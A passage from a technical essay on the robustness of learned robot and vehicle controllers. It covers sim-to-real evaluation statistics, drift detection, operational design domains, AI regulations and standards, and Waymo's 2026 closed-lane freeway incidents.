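The mismatch is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state. L is the most that the remaining real cost can change per unit of distance between states, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the mismatch is multiplied by 99·L. If L is 0.1 per centimetre, an average mismatch of half a centimetre per step can add almost 5 to the total cost.

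Calculating the mismatch between the simulators and the real plant requires data from the plant. SPiDR instead uses a penalty based on how much its randomized simulators disagree, multiplied by a constant that the designer chooses. This works when the real plant resembles the simulated ones. If the simulators all omit the same delay, they may agree closely on a wrong prediction, and the penalty will be too small. The safety guarantee assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch, which designers cannot confirm using simulated data.

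### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

Real trials are slow. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, puts the number needed to measure one success rate to within 10 points at about 100, and the number of paired trials needed to tell two simulators' correlations apart at several hundred. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, reduce the number of real trials by using them to correct a large simulated sample. In its simplest form,

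estimate = average of N simulated scores + average of (real − simulated) over n pairs

The second term measures the simulator's bias. Suppose a policy succeeds in 72% of 2,000 simulated scenes. The engineers run another 100 scenes both in simulation and on the robot, and the policy succeeds in 70 of them in simulation and 60 on the robot. The correction is −10 points, so the estimated success rate on the robot is 62%.

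Its precision depends on how often the paired outcomes differ. Suppose 12 scenes succeed only in simulation and 2 only on the robot. The variance of the difference is then 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13, and the variance of the estimate is

0.13/100 + 0.72·0.28/2,000 = 0.0014

This gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 7.3 points, compared with 9.6 points for the 100 real trials alone. Matching that interval without the simulator would take about 70 more real trials. More simulation would barely narrow it, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

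If 20 scenes had succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the robot, the bias would be the same, but the variance of the difference would be 0.29. The variance of the real outcomes is only 0.24, so the engineers would do better to ignore the simulator. The simulator's errors do harm here only when they vary from scene to scene.

By this standard, Hickok's simulator would not help either, even though it ranked the policies perfectly. Averaged over the five policies, the variance of the difference between simulated and real outcomes is about 0.25, while the variance of the real outcomes is 0.19. Running each arrangement many times in simulation and averaging the results would reduce the variance of the difference. Badithela and colleagues similarly averaged over 20 slightly different starting positions for each real one.

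Their intervals do not rely on the bell-curve approximation used here and are valid for small samples. They used 60 paired tests of a robot arm that picks up objects.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three positions | −0.05 | None |

Dropping one difficult starting position made the simulator useless for π0, because it could not capture the subtle differences in real performance that remained. The proof also requires the paired and the purely simulated scenes to come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the pairs used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulated objects came from a public library, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that the two collections are alike. The method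 estimates average performance, not the probability of rare failures.

### Setting ranges from field data

Engineers can make a simulator's variations more realistic by taking them from logs. Suppose a company estimates the strength of each car's steering motor from the car's recorded movements. Some of the spread in these estimates comes from measurement error. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05 and each has a standard error of 0.03, the true strengths have a standard deviation of √(0.05² − 0.03²) = 0.04.

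A simple test range for a quantity runs from the lowest to the highest value logged in the fleet. If the next car comes from the same population as the n logged cars, its value is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1, so the chance that it falls outside the range is 2/(n + 1), ignoring measurement error. With 99 logged cars, this chance is 2% for one quantity, but the chance that at least one of seven quantities is out of range can be as high as 14%.

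Testing each quantity separately also ignores correlations between them. If heavily loaded cars tend to have worn brakes, sampling load and wear independently will produce too few cars with both. Sampling all of a logged car's values together preserves such combinations.

Logs contain no data on conditions the operator avoided. A company that keeps its cars in the depot during storms has no storm data, just as the recordings of the four-legged robot contained no falls. Engineers have to extend the ranges beyond the logs using judgement or special tests.

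### Detecting degradation in use

A plant can also leave the tested range after deployment, for example through wear. A robust controller makes wear harder to detect because it compensates for it. One way to detect wear is to compare each movement with the one that the nominal model predicts. Suppose the car in the lane example has k = 0.5, a perfect position sensor and random gusts with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per step. If its motor weakens to four fifths of nominal strength, the standard deviation of its position rises only from 1.15 to 1.25 centimetres. The prediction errors are now correlated with the steering commands, but the gusts add so much noise that the estimated loss of strength takes about 580 steps to reach three standard errors from zero.

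Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, tested a detector that needs neither the policy's parameters nor its reward. It calculates

P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

where S is the observation, A the action and S′ the next observation. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and I is the number of bits that the observation and action together reveal about the next observation. If each of the three has an entropy of 2 bits and the first two fully determine the third, P is 2/6, or one third. The detector also tracks the uncertainty that remains about the next observation, the uncertainty that remains when predicting backwards, and the difference between the two. It raises an alarm when any of the four measures moves more than three standard deviations from its earlier average.

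Hafez and colleagues trained 21 policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and let each run normally for 14 episodes. From the fifteenth episode on, they introduced one of eight changes, such as 1% or 3% noise in the observations, 10% stronger gravity or a push on the body. This made 168 trials of 50 episodes each.

| Signal | Changes detected | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four measures | 89.3% | 42 windows (about 2 episodes) |
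| P alone | 73.2% | 74 windows |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 windows (about 9 episodes) |

The comparison favors the new detector because it can raise an alarm on any of four measures, while reward is only one. The study also has no dedicated analysis of false alarms, which could be common. About 120 non-overlapping windows fit into the last 36 episodes. If nothing had changed and each measure were normally distributed, a single measure would leave its three-standard-deviation band in at least one of those windows in 28% of trials, and at least one of four independent measures would do so in 73%. The four measures are related, which lowers the second figure, but the actual windows overlap, which raises both. It is therefore unclear how many of the 89.3% were responses to the change.

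The detector may also have correctly flagged some changes that did no harm. If a policy earns the same reward with 1% noise in its observations, an operator might not want to stop the robot. In other cases, a delay of two episodes is far too long, since a walking robot can fall within a second. The results come from a single simulated robot, so the detector has not yet been shown to work on hardware.

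## Operating limits and required robustness in standards and law

The amount of sensor noise a robot is required to tolerate determines whether it should stop when noise rises by 1%. A manufacturer could choose an operating domain and a tolerance that its controller already meets, so regulators and standards bodies also influence these choices, though they seldom specify numerical values.

### The operational design domain

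The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system's maker declares it fit to operate. For driverless cars, the California Code of Regulations has defined it by features such as geographic area, roadway type and speed range. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, a company seeking to put these cars into public use must identify their domain and describe common conditions in which they could not drive themselves.

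The declaration requires the car to drive safely inside the domain, and to recognize when it is leaving the domain and bring itself to safety. In the regulations, a minimal risk condition is a low-risk state that the car enters automatically when its driving system fails or when a human driver does not respond to a request to take over. On a city street, this may just mean pulling over, but a freeway without a shoulder may have no good place to stop.

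A fallback helps only if something triggers it. For a system designed to drive on freeways by day in good weather, the National Academies describe a detector that could use satellite positioning to check that the car is on a freeway, and cameras to check for darkness, fog and rain. If part of the detector is a learned network, the detector will make mistakes too.

Suppose a car leaves its domain on 1 trip in 100, the detector misses 5% of these exits, and a missed exit ends in a crash one time in 10. Missed exits then cause 50 crashes per million trips. If the car crashes only once per million trips inside its domain, almost all of the risk comes from missed exits, and better driving inside the domain would barely reduce it. If the detector also raises a false alarm on 1% of the trips that stay inside, about half of its alarms are false.

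### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A separate paragraph covers attacks, in which outsiders try to change a system's behavior by exploiting its weaknesses. Engineers make much the same distinction between attacks and ordinary variation.

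The article contains no number and no list of disturbances to test. Its wording fits a worn motor, which is a fault, better than freak snow, which can affect a car that has no fault. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, covers the snow more clearly because it also mentions unexpected situations. The Act also requires providers to state in the instructions for use the level of robustness they have tested. A degradation curve with severities in physical units could meet that requirement, but two providers could still disagree about what level is appropriate.

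Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in eight listed areas. One of these areas is critical infrastructure, which could include a learned controller that serves as a safety component in an electricity network. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, likewise puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

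Even then, the article will not apply directly to most cars and aircraft. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, their own safety legislation still governs them, and the European Commission only has to take requirements like those of Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under that legislation.

### Standards for cars and neural networks

ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", gives car makers more specific guidance. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. In the standard's terms, the sun is a triggering condition and the camera's weakness is a functional insufficiency. Developers classify scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, then try to shrink both hazardous groups.

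Under ISO 21448, the developer sets the acceptance criterion, which might be that the car injures people no more often per mile than human drivers do. The developer then turns this criterion into a validation target, such as a distance to drive without an injury. For the human rate of reported injuries, the zero-failure calculation gives a target of 3.9 million miles. If the developer chose a criterion that allowed ten times as many injuries per mile, the same procedure would require only 390,000 miles.

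ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach, and that of the older ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, to learned components in road vehicles. Developers have to write safety requirements for the network, show that its training and test data cover the intended inputs, and argue from evidence that the remaining errors are tolerable. The document does not set a general limit on the error rate.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any application. Part 1 (2021) surveys ways to assess robustness, and Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a set. One such property is that the network's output stays the same over a stated range of inputs. The standard calls this stability, but it is different from the stability of a feedback loop. Another is that a system cannot reach a failure state over several steps.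 The user must choose the property and the range. Proving that a robot will not drive into nearby objects would be a legitimate use of these methods, even if the robot could no longer follow a person.

### Aviation guidance and flight-control margins

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning that sets objectives and lets applicants propose how to meet them. It divides a trained model's robustness into stability under small input changes and performance in adverse conditions, such as rare or extreme inputs. Applicants also have to define the parameters of the operational design domain and provide a way to monitor them in use. The guidance covers AI that assists or works with a human, and models trained by supervised or unsupervised learning. It leaves reinforcement learning, a common way to train controllers, to later work. In November 2025,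 EASA proposed a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

For conventional flight control, MIL-F-9490D, a US military specification from 1975, requires a gain margin of 6 decibels and a phase margin of 45 degrees for most control loops at frequencies below that of the aircraft's first structural vibration. Six decibels is a factor of about 2, so the loop must remain stable if its gain halves or doubles. Junnarkar and colleagues note that gain and phase margins are so well accepted in aviation that they are part of Federal Aviation Administration regulations.

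Several of the controllers discussed so far can be compared with these figures.

| Controller | Gain increase tolerated | Phase margin | Meets 6 dB and 45°? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane example, k = 0.5 | 12 dB | 76° | Yes |
| Lane example, k = 1 | 6.02 dB | 60° | Yes, just |
| Lane example, k = 1.5 | 2.5 dB | 41° | No |
| Learned policy on Doyle's plant | 0.09 dB | 0.33° | No |
| Neural network with disk margin 0.353 | At least 3.1 dB | At least 20° | Not guaranteed |

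A symmetric disk margin of about 0.83, more than twice what Junnarkar and colleagues required of their network, would guarantee both figures. A loop that meets the specification can still fail under an ordinary change, because the 45-degree rule sets no fixed limit on delay. With k = 1, the car meets the specification, but a one-step delay makes it weave forever.

The same figures are hard to apply to a network that steers from camera images, because no single gain describes its loop.

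### What each rule fixes

Under rules that the California DMV adopted in 2026, most manufacturers applying to deploy driverless cars must certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the intended domain. This number is a minimum amount of testing rather than a performance requirement. Even if nobody were injured in those miles, the 95% upper confidence limit on the injury rate would be almost 80 times the human rate of reported injuries. A condition present in one mile in 10,000 would occur in about five of the test miles.

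| Rule | What it fixes | Evidence that could show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | A duty | Perturbation and fault tests, with the results in the instructions for use |
| ISO 21448 | A procedure, with a number the developer chooses | Failure rates across scenarios, and searches for unknown failures |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A procedure for learned components | The same, plus checks that the data cover the domain |
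| ISO/IEC 24029 | Methods, with a range the user chooses | Proofs over sets of inputs, and reachable sets |
| EASA guidance | Objectives, with means the applicant proposes | Limits on output changes, tests in adverse conditions, tests of the domain monitor |
| MIL-F-9490D | A number for performance | Calculated or measured margins |
| California's deployment rule | A number of test miles | Driving records |

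The only performance figure in the table is also the oldest. Engineers could agree on it because a control loop's gain and phase mean the same thing in every aircraft. There is no comparable scale for lighting, roadworks or other drivers' behavior, so the newer rules mostly require developers to choose a scale and justify it.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

The freeway incidents that led to California's ban on Waymo in November 2026 show why the boundaries of an operating domain matter. According to an August 2026 company statement, Waymo's declared domain, as last approved by the DMV, covered all types of roadway accessible for ride-hailing, including freeways (Waymo, 2026).

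There were incidents before those in November. Waymo describes the spring entries in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cover the autumn entries.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
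|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past ramp closure signs | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began to return to freeways on 25 June |
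| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | California barred driverless freeway operation on 11 November; Waymo then stopped it nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV noted that the November incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The DMV's order remains in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had used freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

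The recall report lists two causes, joined by "and/or". The software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A closed lane could be considered outside the domain because it is not accessible for ride-hailing, and the first cause gives some support to the view that the cars drove well inside the domain but failed to detect its edge. Under the second cause, a car that detects the cones and drives between them anyway has made a bad decision, which a better detector would not prevent. Because of the "and/or", the report does not show how many entries each cause explains.

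This is better described as a failure inside the domain. The cars approached the closures on open freeways, where roadworks are routine, and staying out of closed lanes is as much a part of freeway driving as staying out of oncoming traffic. If entering a forbidden lane counted as leaving the domain, a company could classify almost any serious error that way, and no one could refute its claim that its cars drive safely inside the domain.

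Once a car had entered a construction zone, the duty to get out safely also applied. The cars failed at this too, since, according to the recall report, they could drive through such zones at speed. The June software was meant to slow a car down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, and Waymo made more remote assistance available for cars that had entered one.

The incidents alone aren't enough to calculate a failure rate. The report on the spring entries doesn't count the closures that cars passed correctly. If the cars met 1,000 closures in the autumn, 11 incidents would mean a rate of about 1 in 90, and if they met 100,000, about 1 in 9,000. The incidents also came in groups, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, so the 11 autumn incidents may come from only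 a few confusing closures. The usual formulas assume independent runs, so each closure should count as one run, however many cars pass it. The 3,000 runs without a failure needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 would have to be at 3,000 different closures.

The California DMV's order prohibits driverless freeway testing as well as operation. For now, evidence for a fix will have to come from elsewhere, such as simulation or test tracks, where the test designers choose what the cones look like.

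### The dispute over narrow domains

After a series of incidents, the California DMV narrowed Waymo's operating domain by adding a freeway restriction to its deployment permit, as Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. According to The Robot Report, the state's 2026 rules allow the DMV to limit a fleet's size, locations, speed and weather conditions when public safety requires it.

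The main argument for narrow domains is that they make claims testable. A proof needs a set of conditions, and a random test needs a distribution to draw from. A given number of test miles also provides more evidence about a small domain. If a company splits its 50,000 test miles between two 10-mile routes in dry weather, its cars will pass every junction about 2,500 times. If it spreads the same miles over every type of road in a state, its cars may pass some junctions once and most of them never. A company that starts with a narrow domain can add routes, rain and darkness one at a time, with evidence for each. The National Academies committee treats operation inside the domain as a precondition for any safety guarantee.

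The same committee also provides the best argument against relying on such limits. It describes settings such as roads and hospitals as open worlds, where a system will encounter new things even inside its domain. No list of conditions can include an object that nobody has thought of, so the system has to detect novelty itself. The committee explains that it will sometimes fail to do so because a network learns to represent only the differences that matter for its training task. If all the lane closures in its training data had closely spaced cones, the network may never have learned to represent spacing, and it could mistake a closure with wide gaps for an open lane with some cones nearby.

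The committee concludes that developers have to collect data on each novelty, retrain the perception system and adjust the planner for as long as the system is in use. This also weakens the case for narrow domains, because a test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Waymo's June update was supposed to improve recognition of construction zones, but by October its cars were entering closed lanes again.

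A car also leaves a narrow domain more often. In the earlier example, the car left its domain on 1 trip in 100, and missed exits caused 50 crashes per million trips. If a narrower domain raises the exit rate to 1 trip in 20, missed exits cause 250 crashes per million trips, which is far worse even if the car never crashes inside the domain.

However, that calculation assumes the detector still misses 5% of exits, and the miss rate depends on which conditions define the boundary. A car can check its location, its speed and the time of day almost without error. If only conditions like these define the narrower domain and the detector misses 1 exit in 10,000, missed exits cause one crash in two million trips. To check a condition such as "no fog" or "no closed lanes", the car relies on the same fallible perception it uses to drive. How easily the car can recognize the boundary may therefore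 matter more than how narrow the domain is.

Freeways can be excluded from the operating domain because a map shows where they are, but excluding closed lanes would have achieved nothing, since the cars had trouble recognizing and avoiding them. The same applies to floods. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch it could not cross on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) refers to operational changes made that day. A company can use forecasts and a map to keep cars away from roads that tend to flood, but judging the depth of the water ahead depends on the car's perception.

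City streets, which Waymo's cars still use, also have hazards that no map shows. On the day it recalled its cars over closed freeway lanes, Waymo issued a second recall because the cars had failed to stay stopped for police officers' hand signals. Rivers reports that Waymo had already fixed this with a software update. Police officers can direct traffic at any junction, so a company can't exclude them from its cars' operating domain and still run a taxi service.
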